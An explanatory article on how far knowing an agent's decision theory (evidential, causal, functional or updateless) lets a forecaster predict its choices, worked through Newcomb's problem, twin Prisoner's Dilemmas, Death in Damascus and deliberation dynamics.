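# Predicting the actions of agents with known decision theories

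## What a decision theory says and what a prediction needs

A decision theory is a rule that selects an option for an agent, given the agent's beliefs, goals and available options. Philosophers and economists have mostly studied such rules to work out what a rational person should choose when the outcome is uncertain. If an agent always follows a particular rule, someone who knows the rule should also be able to predict at least some of the agent's choices.

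In the simplest case, one agent is about to choose, and one forecaster knows which decision theory the agent follows. The forecaster is outside the decision problem and cannot affect it, unlike the predictors that some problems contain, whose forecasts change what the agent stands to gain. How much the forecaster can conclude depends first on what the theory contains.

### Expected utility

The standard theories all describe an agent by its beliefs, goals and options. Its beliefs are represented by probabilities, numbers between 0 and 1 that measure its confidence in each possibility. Its goals are represented by utilities, numbers that measure how much it wants each outcome. The agent need not be selfish, since utilities can reflect anything it cares about. Its options are the acts it can perform at the moment of choice. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its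 possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act. The agent picks an act with the highest expected utility.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has had fun instead; failing is worth −8 after studying and −2 after having fun. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. A forecaster who knew these utilities and probabilities, and that the student maximises expected utility, could predict that she will study.

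Decision theorists of every school agree about the student, because studying helps to cause passing. They part ways when an act and an outcome go together for some other reason. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat the rival theories as versions of a single formula:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) · U(o)

Here a is an act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and the dispute is about the meaning of "if".

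### Three readings of "if"

In evidential decision theory (EDT), "if" means ordinary conditional probability: how likely the outcome is, given the news that the agent performs the act.

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

In causal decision theory (CDT), the agent asks what the act would bring about. The philosopher David Lewis stated the theory in 1981 in terms of hypotheses K, each of which is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives his formula as

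EU(a) = Σ P(K) · U(K & a)

with the sum running over the hypotheses. The weights P(K) stay the same whichever act the agent considers, so an act gains nothing from being a sign of some good thing that it does not cause.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the difference with two sentences. The first is that if Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did. This is plainly true, since Kennedy died of gunshot wounds. The second is that if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have. This is a claim about how events would have gone had Oswald acted differently, and anyone who thinks he acted alone will reject it. An EDT agent uses the first kind of conditional to reason about its own possible acts, and a CDT agent uses the second.

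Logical decision theories (LDT) are a family in which the agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Functional decision theory (FDT), the member of the family that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, has the formula

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(D = a)) · U(o)

D stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting D to a, recomputing whatever depends on D, and leaving everything else unchanged. CDT fits the same notation if D instead stands for the agent's physical act. The difference matters when something else also depends on the procedure's output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator influences the other, but if both work and one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048,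 the other will too. So when an FDT agent imagines choosing differently, it also imagines that accurate predictions of its choice were different.

The FDT formula is less well founded than the other two. A deterministic procedure has only one output on a given input, so supposing any other output means supposing something logically false, and nobody has a general method for working out what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent has a correct map of what depends on its procedure. They say that deriving such a map is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. A forecaster also needs the agent's map to apply the formula.

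Updateless decision theory (UDT), another member of the family, goes back to Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai pictured an agent that can read its own source code S, holds all its memories and sensory data in a string X, and has to choose an output Y. In the version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes, the agent begins by choosing a policy f, a plan that assigns an output to every input it might receive:

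EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

The sum is over possible courses of events E, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E supposing its policy is f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility before consulting its actual input X, then returns f*(X) without revising the policy. Dai's original version instead looked for the best output for the one input received, so a forecaster who knows only that an agent "uses UDT" doesn't know which of the two procedures it follows. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to define FDT over policies, but they write their formulas for single acts because both versions give the same answers to the problems in their paper.

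### Newcomb's problem

The best-known test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent cannot change the contents of either box.

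| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that dollars measure utility and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. For an EDT agent, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one box. A CDT agent assigns some probability p to the opaque box being full, and p is the same whatever it does. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so it takes both boxes for every value of p. An FDT agent gets the same values as the EDT agent and takes one box, but its reason is that the output of its decision procedure determines both its action and what a competent predictor foresaw. Certain beliefs on the agent's part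 can reverse these standard verdicts.

EDT and FDT agree here but disagree in a medical example. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version in which the utilities are 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for abstaining without cancer, −9 for smoking with cancer and −10 for abstaining with cancer. The agent's probability of cancer is 0.8 given that it smokes and 0.2 given that it does not. EDT's formula yields −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so the EDT agent abstains. A CDT agent holds the probability of cancer fixed, finds that smoking is better by 1 whether or not it has cancer, and smokes. An FDT agent also smokes, because a gene does not run or predict anyone's decision procedure.

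Choosing by policy leads to different actions when the agent can see what the predictor did. In a variant by Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the $1,000,000 only if it foresees that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, will leave the $1,000 behind. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes, since by then they know it is there. A UDT agent compares whole plans. With a 99% accurate predictor, the plan "leave the $1,000 if the million is there, take both boxes if it is not" has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The plan "take both boxes whatever I see" has an expected value of $11,000. The UDT agent therefore adopts the first plan and leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million.

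Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million. Two-boxers reply that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both boxes whatever she had seen, so the agent may as well take both without hearing from her. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, holds that two-boxing is rational but grants that most one-boxers get $1 million and most two-boxers get $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the same facts and conclude that one-boxing is rational. The two camps disagree about which agent is rational, but a forecaster only needs to know what each agent will do, and they agree about that.

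### The Prisoner's Dilemma

An agent's predictor can be another agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect without communicating. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's utility first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

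Game theorists usually analyse such a table by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium here. If both players defect, a player who switches alone to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. If both cooperate, either player can go from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting.

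Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical, deterministic agents who each know that the other is identical. A CDT agent assigns some fixed probability p to the other's cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so both agents defect and each gets 1. A UDT agent reasons that a single algorithm determines both moves, so it compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. An EDT agent also cooperates, since its own cooperation is conclusive evidence of its twin's. Mutual cooperation is still not a Nash equilibrium, because either player would gain by defecting if the other's strategy stayed fixed. An LDT agent facing its own copy does not treat the copy's strategy as fixed, so a forecaster who knew only the payoff table and predicted the equilibrium would be wrong about these cooperating pairs.

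### Advice and description

All these predictions assume that the agent does what its theory recommends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes normative decision theory, which concerns the choices people ought to be disposed to make, from descriptive decision theory, which concerns the choices they are in fact disposed to make. The same formula can serve either purpose. It can be correct as advice however many people ignore it, but it supports a prediction only if it describes how the agent actually chooses.

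People often choose differently from what expected utility theory recommends. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices between lotteries. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Allais claimed that many people choose the certain million in the first and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. No assignment of utilities to the prizes can make both choices maximise expected utility. If winning nothing has utility 0, preferring the certain million requires 0.11 × U($1M) to exceed 0.10 × U($5M), and preferring the 10% chance of $5 million requires the reverse. When Slovic and Tversky ran the experiment in 1974, 17 of their 29 subjects chose as Allais had claimed.

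At a symposium in Paris in 1952, Allais also put such choices to Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the standard foundation for maximising expected utility. Savage's answers violated his own theory. On reflection, he decided that his preferences had been mistaken and kept the axioms. A forecast based on his theory would have got his choices wrong, even though he sincerely accepted it. Reflection does not always remove such violations. In 1968 MacCrimmon found that many business executives corrected some violations after hearing arguments for and against the principles, but were much less willing to give up the kind of choice that Allais had described. The Arbital introduction similarly warns that FDT is "not always a good descriptive theory of human behavior".

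Artificial and imaginary agents can follow their theories more closely. Yudkowsky and Soares note that one may read their equations as constraints on the agent's reasoning, as advice, or as a step-by-step procedure that could be programmed into a machine, and the characters in their examples follow the equations exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on CDT describes maximising expected utility as either a procedure for reaching a decision or a standard for judging the decision afterwards. An agent that meets the standard by habit or instinct makes the same choices as one that follows the procedure, wherever there is a single best option. For prediction, then, a "CDT agent" is one that chooses what CDT's formula ranks highest, whether or not it calculates, and likewise for the other theories.

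### What the forecaster has to add

Even an agent that follows its decision theory perfectly can't be predicted from the theory alone, because the formulas leave some inputs unspecified. The forecaster has to supply the following:

- The agent's beliefs. Every formula takes the agent's own probabilities as an input, and these may differ from the forecaster's. For a CDT agent they include a view of what causes what, and for an LDT agent a view of what depends on its decision procedure.
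- The agent's utilities. In the puzzles, dollars stand in for utility. An actual agent may care about its reputation, other people, or something that the forecaster has not thought of.
- The options. A deterministic program in a deterministic environment will take exactly one action, and Soares and Fallenstein observe that it may not be easy to identify the others that it "could have taken". The list may include commitments, acts that restrict or penalise the agent's later choices.
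- The timing. The forecaster has to know when the agent chooses in relation to what it observes, to any prediction of its choice, and to any chance to bind itself. With advance notice of Drescher's transparent boxes, CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to leave the $1,000; once they see the million, they take both boxes.
- The agent's computing limits. The formulas require a sum over every outcome for every act, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that with a realistic model of the world the calculation would be intractable. Herbert Simon, whose 1955 definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes, wanted a theory of behaviour that fits the information and "computational capacities" that organisms actually have. A forecaster of a real agent has to know what it can work out before it must act.

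## Filling in the agent's beliefs, goals and circumstances

In a story by Nate Soares, who helped devise FDT, an entity called Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another and sets both in front of an LDT agent. Omicron tells the agent that it may take either box or both, and that Omicron has already chosen whether to fill the first one. The LDT agent takes both. This surprises a CDT agent, which thought that LDT agents one-box.

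Omicron's game resembles Newcomb's problem, except that Omicron filled the first box without predicting or otherwise considering what the agent would do. The contents therefore don't depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure. Whatever probability the agent gives to the box being full, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one. An LDT agent therefore takes both, as would CDT and EDT agents with the same beliefs. A forecaster who expects the LDT agent to take one box because it does so in Newcomb's problem will be wrong.

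The forecaster also has to know what the agent believes about Omicron, which may differ from what Omicron did. Suppose an LDT agent gives probability r to the hypothesis that Omicron is a perfect predictor who filled the box only if it foresaw one-boxing, and otherwise thinks the contents have nothing to do with its choice. One-boxing gains the agent an expected r × $1,000,000 and costs it $1,000, so it takes one box if r is above 0.001. Even a slight suspicion that Omicron is such a predictor would therefore lead the agent to leave the $1,000 behind, and it would gain nothing by doing so if the suspicion were wrong.

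Soares points out that LDT agents maximise utility and have no built-in preference for one-boxing or cooperating. An LDT agent that wants only paperclips will cooperate with another LDT agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma only when it expects to get more paperclips that way. CDT agents have no built-in preference for defecting, either. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that twins can be made to cooperate by changing what they care about, without changing their decision theory. Suppose a CDT agent faces the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1 from the earlier table and cares about its twin's payoff as much as its own, so that its utility is the sum of the two. If the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 3. If the twin defects, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 2. The agent therefore cooperates whatever it expects its twin to do, but a forecaster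 who took the numbers in the table for its utilities would predict that it defects.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

Statements of Newcomb's problem usually call the predictor "reliable" or "very good". For an EDT agent, a much weaker predictor will do. Let p be the agent's probability that the prediction is correct, and suppose it is the same for both choices. With the usual payoffs, the EDT agent one-boxes when

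p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

which simplifies to p > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. An FDT agent has the same threshold, as long as it thinks that the predictor does better than chance by anticipating the output of its decision procedure. A standard CDT agent has no threshold.

The threshold is so low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. With $500,000 in the transparent box, the EDT agent would need p to be above 0.75 to take only the opaque box, and with $1,000,000 in it, no predictor would be accurate enough. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, argue that problems with this structure are fairly common because a weak predictor is enough when the stakes are high. Employers predict whether their staff are trustworthy, and spouses predict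 whether their partners will be faithful. These high-stakes predictions are often wrong, but they are better than chance. Someone predicting an AI system may do better still by reading its source code.

Overall accuracy can mislead the forecaster, though. What matters to an EDT agent is how much its choice changes the probability that the opaque box is full, and it one-boxes only if

P(full | one-box) − P(full | two-box) > 0.001

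A predictor who always forecasts one-boxing, in a population where 90% of people one-box, is right 90% of the time. But the opaque box is full for everybody, so the probability that it is full is the same whether an agent one-boxes or two-boxes. An EDT agent who understands this takes both boxes.

The forecaster also needs to know how the predictor makes its prediction. Suppose the predictor looks only for a gene that nearly all two-boxers carry and nearly all one-boxers lack. An EDT agent who knows nothing about its own genes takes one box, since doing so is good evidence that it lacks the gene and that the box is full. If the same agent has already had a genetic test, it learns nothing more about the box from its choice, so it takes both. An FDT agent takes both with or without the test, because the predictor isn't modeling its decision procedure. So a forecaster who knows whether the agent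 follows EDT or FDT, and that the predictor is 99% accurate, still can't tell how many boxes the agent will take.

### A CDT agent that may be a simulation

A CDT agent may have reason to think it might be able to affect what is in the boxes. The predictor could make very accurate predictions by running a detailed simulation of the agent and seeing what the simulation chooses. The simulated agent would seem to face the same two boxes, and its choice would cause the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty.

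Several researchers arrived at this idea independently, among them the computer scientists Radford Neal and Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. It assumes that a good enough simulation of a brain would have experiences indistinguishable from the original's, a view that a researcher quoted in FQxI's *Outside the Box* calls widely held. If that assumption is right, the agent can't tell from its experiences whether it is the person or the simulation.

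Suppose that the agent gives credence q to being the simulation, and that it cares about how much money the real agent ends up with. If it is the simulation, one-boxing earns the real agent $1,000,000. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs it $1,000. It therefore takes one box when

q × 1,000,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000

that is, when q is more than about 0.001. With q at one half, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate that one-boxing is better by $499,500. The agent is still a CDT agent, since it counts only what its act would cause. It has merely become unsure which act it is performing.

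The conclusion also depends on whose money the agent wants. If each copy cares only about what it receives itself, and the simulated copy receives nothing either way, then one-boxing gains the agent nothing if it is simulated and loses it $1,000 if it is not. Such an agent takes both boxes unless it is certain that it is simulated.

Even when the agent knows exactly how the predictor works, it may not be obvious what q should be. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75% of the time. It tosses a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box, and on tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. The agent faces the choice once on heads and twice on tails, once in simulation and once in reality. This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone is woken once if a coin lands heads and twice if it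 lands tails, and philosophers disagree about what probability she should give to each result when she wakes. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at 1/2 and split it between the two awakenings, so they would set q to 1/4. "Thirders" give equal credence to all three situations, so they would set q to 1/3.

With $1,000 in the transparent box, both figures are far above the threshold, and the halfer and the thirder each take one box. If the transparent box holds $400,000 instead, the thirder compares 1/3 × $1,000,000, about $333,000, with 2/3 × $400,000, about $267,000, and takes one box. The halfer compares 1/4 × $1,000,000 = $250,000 with 3/4 × $400,000 = $300,000 and takes both. The two agents have the same decision theory and goal, and they agree on every fact about the predictor. They differ only in how they divide their credence among the positions they might occupy.

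Cooper and colleagues investigate whether beliefs of this kind can make CDT agree with the best policy in general. They consider problems in which the behaviour of other parts of the world, such as a predictor or a twin, depends on the agent's policy, which may include randomising. Their benchmark is the ex ante optimal policy, the one with the highest expected utility before the problem begins, taking this dependence into account. In Newcomb's problem that policy is one-boxing.

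An earlier theorem by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein covers the case in which the others are exact copies of the agent. If a CDT agent with thirder beliefs expects to follow any ex ante optimal policy, it has no reason to deviate. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and twins that aren't exact copies, as long as their behaviour is a differentiable function of the agent's policy. Roughly, a tiny change in the agent's probabilities has to produce a proportionally tiny change in theirs. If the function is continuous but not differentiable, they can still construct a series of approximating problems containing literal simulations, with CDT policies that approach the ex ante optimal ones.

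The theorem guarantees that the best policy is among those the agent could settle on, but there may be others, so a forecaster may not be able to predict the agent's policy from the theorem alone. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a more indecisive twin, who has to cooperate on two separate occasions for it to count. Dorothea could settle on never cooperating, on cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, or on cooperating with a probability of about 0.88. The last is the best policy available to her, and 0.36 is the worst. CDT can also fail to give a single stable answer in other problems.

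The results also need substantial assumptions. The agent must be able to randomise, and it must want the same thing whichever of the possible positions it is in. The others must randomise independently each time they act, and the dependence on the agent's probabilities must have no jumps. A predictor who leaves the box empty if there is any chance of two-boxing would violate this last condition, since a tiny change in the agent's probabilities can change the prediction completely. Cooper and colleagues prove that once jumps are allowed, there is a problem whose only ex ante optimal policy a CDT agent cannot reach under any reasonable beliefs about its position. By "reasonable" they mean, roughly, that the agent takes seriously the possibility of being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and gives no credence to being in a situation that cannot arise.

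### Choices in sequence

When an EDT agent makes several choices in a row, should it treat only its next act as evidence, or also the acts it plans to take later?

Everitt and colleagues show that evidential decision theory has two coherent versions, which differ in what the agent conditions on. In action-evidential decision theory, the agent conditions only on the act it is about to perform. In policy-evidential decision theory, it conditions on its whole plan for the rest of its life, including what it would do in situations that may never come up. The two versions are equivalent when the agent makes only one choice.

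In one example of a disagreement, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and harmless but more common among infected agents, so in the one-step version an EDT agent refuses to do it, as it refused to smoke in the earlier medical case. In the longer version, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and then may or may not meet a kitten.

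A simplified calculation with the utilities from their example shows how the two versions differ. An untreated infection is worth −10, petting a kitten is worth 1, and going to the doctor leaves the agent at −4 whether or not it was infected. Suppose that half of all agents have the parasite, that 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones would pet a kitten, and that an agent has a 20% chance of meeting one. Then only 20% of the agents who wouldn't pet a kitten are infected.

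- The policy-evidential agent knows that it wouldn't pet a kitten, and counts this as good news at once. It puts its chance of infection at 20%, so staying away from the doctor is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2. That beats −4, and it stays away.
- The action-evidential agent gets the good news only if a kitten turns up and it refuses. In the 80% of cases without a kitten, its chance of infection is still one half. Staying away is worth 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−2) = −4.4, so it goes to the doctor.
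- The CDT agent's chance of infection stays at one half throughout. If it stayed away it would pet any kitten it met, which is worth −5 + 0.2 × 1 = −4.8, so it also goes to the doctor.

Everitt and colleagues require that a policy-evidential agent would still want to carry out each step of its plan when the time came. The requirement rules out most plans that abuse this sort of reasoning, such as a plan to do something wildly out of character if it rains, made in order to make rain less likely. Once it was raining, the strange act would usually not be the best one.

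CDT has only one sequential version. A CDT agent doesn't treat its acts as evidence, so it makes no difference whether it considers the next act or the whole plan. Unlike the EDT agents' choices, its choices depend on how its model of the world divides uncertainty between facts that are already settled but hidden and chance events still to come. Everitt and colleagues show that two models can give every sequence of acts and observations the same probability and still lead a CDT agent to different choices, because they divide the uncertainty differently. For example, a CDT agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem if its model had no hidden facts and treated the contents of the opaque box as a chance event following the choice. Everitt and colleagues say there is no general principle for how to divide the uncertainty.

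What the agent has seen before it chooses can matter just as much. In another of their examples, the agent may look inside the opaque box before deciding. Both kinds of EDT agent avoid looking because they know they would take both boxes after seeing the contents, which would be bad news about what the box contains. The CDT agent takes both boxes either way, so it doesn't care whether it looks.

### When two computations count as the same

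For an FDT agent, the forecaster has to know which other things the agent regards as running its decision procedure. Two identical calculators are an easy case. The philosopher William MacAskill describes a harder one, in which a foreign calculator is just like an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign where ours would not and omits it where ours would show one. It might be computing different answers, or the same answers in a notation where the minus sign means something else. MacAskill thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether it and an ordinary calculator run the same algorithm. If he is right, an FDT agent's choice may depend on a question that has no answer.

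In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises a related worry about whether an FDT agent holds its outputs for other problems fixed when it imagines its procedure giving a different output in the present one. If those outputs can change too, the agent will sometimes choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different kind of problem. Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a rule for this, so two FDT agents that settle the question differently could make different choices.

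Schwarz's most striking example concerns a man deciding whether to have children, who is certain that having them would make his life miserable. He follows FDT, and he has reason to think that his father did too and faced the same choice. He would also rather exist in misery than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. So the man has children and is miserable. A CDT agent in his place would have none, because his father's decision is long past. Schwarz asks why the man should imagine a change in FDT's recommendations. The man could suppose only that he himself is the sort of agent who has no children, which is an ordinary possibility rather than a mathematical falsehood and wouldn't require his father to have been any different.

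One defender of FDT has answered with a variant called pragmatic FDT, which does not define sameness in the abstract. The agent first works out which option CDT recommends and how much that option is worth. It then looks for parts of the world that match its own decision process up to a relabelling of inputs and outputs. A process g matches the agent's process f if g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹, where φ is the relabelling. The ordinary and the foreign calculator match, since φ only has to add or remove minus signs. For each candidate match, the agent calculates what it could gain by choosing as if it also controlled the matching process, weighted by the probability that the match is real. If none of these values is higher than that of the CDT option, the agent does what CDT recommends.

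The variant gives definite answers where the original is vague. The agent takes one box if the predictor simulates it, because it finds the match between itself and the simulation. If the predictor looks at its genes instead, the agent finds no such match and takes both boxes. If the agent can detect whether it is being simulated, it takes one box in the simulation and both in reality, and collects $1,001,000.

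But pragmatic FDT can lead to the same choice in Schwarz's example. If the man has good evidence that his father ran the same procedure on the same problem, his father's deliberation looks like a match, and the man will still have children. The agent recognises matches by ordinary methods such as inspecting code, testing how another system responds to a wide range of inputs, and checking a predictor's record. An agent that is good at this may take one box where a less capable one falls back on CDT and takes both. So a forecaster would have to know how well the agent finds matches and what evidence it has, as well as which theory it follows.

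### Specifying the case

Before applying any of the formulas, then, a forecaster should be able to answer these questions:

- Does the agent think that anything in its situation depends on a prediction of its choice, and how confident is it? In the standard problem, a connection with a probability of 0.001 can be enough to change an LDT agent's act.
- How does the agent think that the predictor works? A simulation of the agent and a genetic test can be equally accurate and still lead an FDT agent to different choices.
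- What does the agent want, apart from the payoffs written in the table?
- Could it be a simulation, as far as it knows? If so, how does it divide its credence between the positions it might be in, and does it care about the real agent's payoff?
- What will it have observed by the time it chooses?
- If it follows EDT and has several choices to make, does it treat its later plans as evidence now?
- If it follows CDT, which facts does its model of the world treat as already settled?
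- If it follows FDT, which other processes does it count as running its own procedure, and does it hold that procedure's answers to other problems fixed?

The same gaps make it hard to infer an agent's theory from its choice. Everitt and colleagues implemented their three sequential theories as programs, which chose as follows on four of their problems.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
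|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb's problem, with the option of looking first | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | Doesn't pet | Doesn't pet | Pets |
| Kitten, with the option of a doctor | Doctor, doesn't pet | No doctor, doesn't pet | Doctor, pets |

Only the last row of the table separates all three theories, and there the observer needs to know both what the agent does about the doctor and what it would do with a kitten. The table also assumes that the agents share the same beliefs and goals. An agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem might follow EDT, FDT or UDT, or it might follow CDT and suspect that it is a simulation. An agent that leaves the kitten alone might follow EDT and worry about parasites, or follow CDT and dislike cats.

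## Checking that the theory gives one stable answer

A forecaster may know an agent's decision theory, beliefs, utilities and options and still be unable to predict which act the agent will choose. Sometimes two acts are tied for highest in the theory's ranking. In other cases, the theory ranks one act highest until the agent starts to expect to perform it, and then ranks another act higher.

### Ties

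An agent that has to take one of two identical $20 notes has no reason to prefer either, and all the theories permit both choices. A forecaster can predict that the agent will end up $20 richer, but can't predict which note it will take without knowing something else about the agent, such as a habit of taking whatever is nearer.

The agent's payoff can also be unpredictable in a tie. *Decision and foreknowledge* (Gallow 2022) describes an agent choosing between a left and a right box that always contain the same amount. An accurate predictor has put $100 in each box if it predicted that the agent would take the left one, and $10 in each if it predicted the right one. An EDT agent expects $100 if it takes the left box and $10 if it takes the right, so it takes the left. If a CDT agent has credence L that it will take the left box, it values each box at 100L + 10(1 − L) dollars, so the boxes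 are tied whatever L is. A forecaster can't tell whether the CDT agent will leave with $100 or $10.

A tiny bonus is enough to break a tie. If someone tapes a cent to the right-hand box, the CDT agent takes that box and finds $10 in it.

### Death in Damascus

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) presents a harder problem. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew he would find him in Aleppo.

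Suppose the man knows that Death works from a very reliable appointment book, which already names a city. Deciding to go to Aleppo is then evidence that the book names Aleppo, in which case he would be safer in Damascus. Deciding to stay in Damascus is likewise evidence that he would be safer in Aleppo.

An uneven version, in which one city is slightly more attractive than the other, separates the theories. Say that Death predicts correctly with probability 0.9 whichever city the agent chooses, that survival is worth 100 and death 0, and that travelling to Aleppo costs 10. Let x be the agent's credence that it will go to Aleppo. Its credence that Death will be there is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x. CDT then values the two acts as follows:

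U(Aleppo) = 100 × (0.9 − 0.8x) − 10 = 80 − 80x

U(Damascus) = 100 × (0.1 + 0.8x) = 10 + 80x

Aleppo and Damascus are each worth 45 when x is 0.4375. If x is lower, Aleppo looks better, and if x is higher, Damascus does. A CDT agent that starts with x = 0.2 values Aleppo at 64 and Damascus at 26, so it leaves for Aleppo if it acts at once. One that starts with x = 0.6 values them at 32 and 58, so it stays in Damascus. The two agents have the same theory, utilities and opinion of Death's accuracy.

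If the agent revises its beliefs as it makes up its mind, it will come to prefer whichever city it has not chosen. Once it is sure that it is going to Aleppo, it values Aleppo at 0 and Damascus at 90. Once it is sure that it is staying in Damascus, it values Aleppo at 80 and Damascus at 10. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) calls an act "causally ratifiable" if it maximises causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent has irrevocably decided on it, and neither act meets this condition.

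An EDT agent stays in Damascus whatever x is, because it values Aleppo at 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 and Damascus at 0.1 × 100 = 10. An FDT agent that believes Death anticipated the output of its decision procedure gets the same figures and also stays. If travel were free, both agents would be indifferent between the cities, and any travel cost would break the tie. For the CDT agent, the cost of 10 only moves the crossing point from 0.5 to 0.4375. Staying would look at least as good as leaving for every value of x only if the cost were at least 80.

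### Deliberation step by step

Causal decision theorists disagree about whether a CDT agent should act on its first ranking of its options. The philosopher Andy Egan interprets CDT as telling agents to do whatever has the best expected outcome given their initial beliefs. Joyce replies that CDT only requires an agent to evaluate its acts by its current beliefs. He thinks the agent should not act on that evaluation until its beliefs take account of all the available evidence about what its acts would cause, including evidence about which way it is leaning. So "CDT agent" can mean one that acts at once or one that deliberates first, and a forecaster has to know which.

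Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and Joyce have all developed accounts of this kind of deliberation. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, describes it as a loop:

1. Calculate the expected utility of every act from current credences.
2. Raise the credence of the act that looks best, and lower the others.
3. Update credences about the world to match.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

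The credences are in equilibrium when they stop changing. How far they move in step 2 depends on the update rule. In one rule from Skyrms's model, the agent multiplies its credence in each act by that act's expected utility, then divides by the average expected utility of all the acts, weighted by its current credences. This rule requires positive utilities. In the uneven Death in Damascus, the agent's credence in going to Aleppo changes as follows.

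| Round | Starting at 0.2 | Starting at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.381 | 0.453 |
| 2 | 0.430 | 0.439 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.438 |

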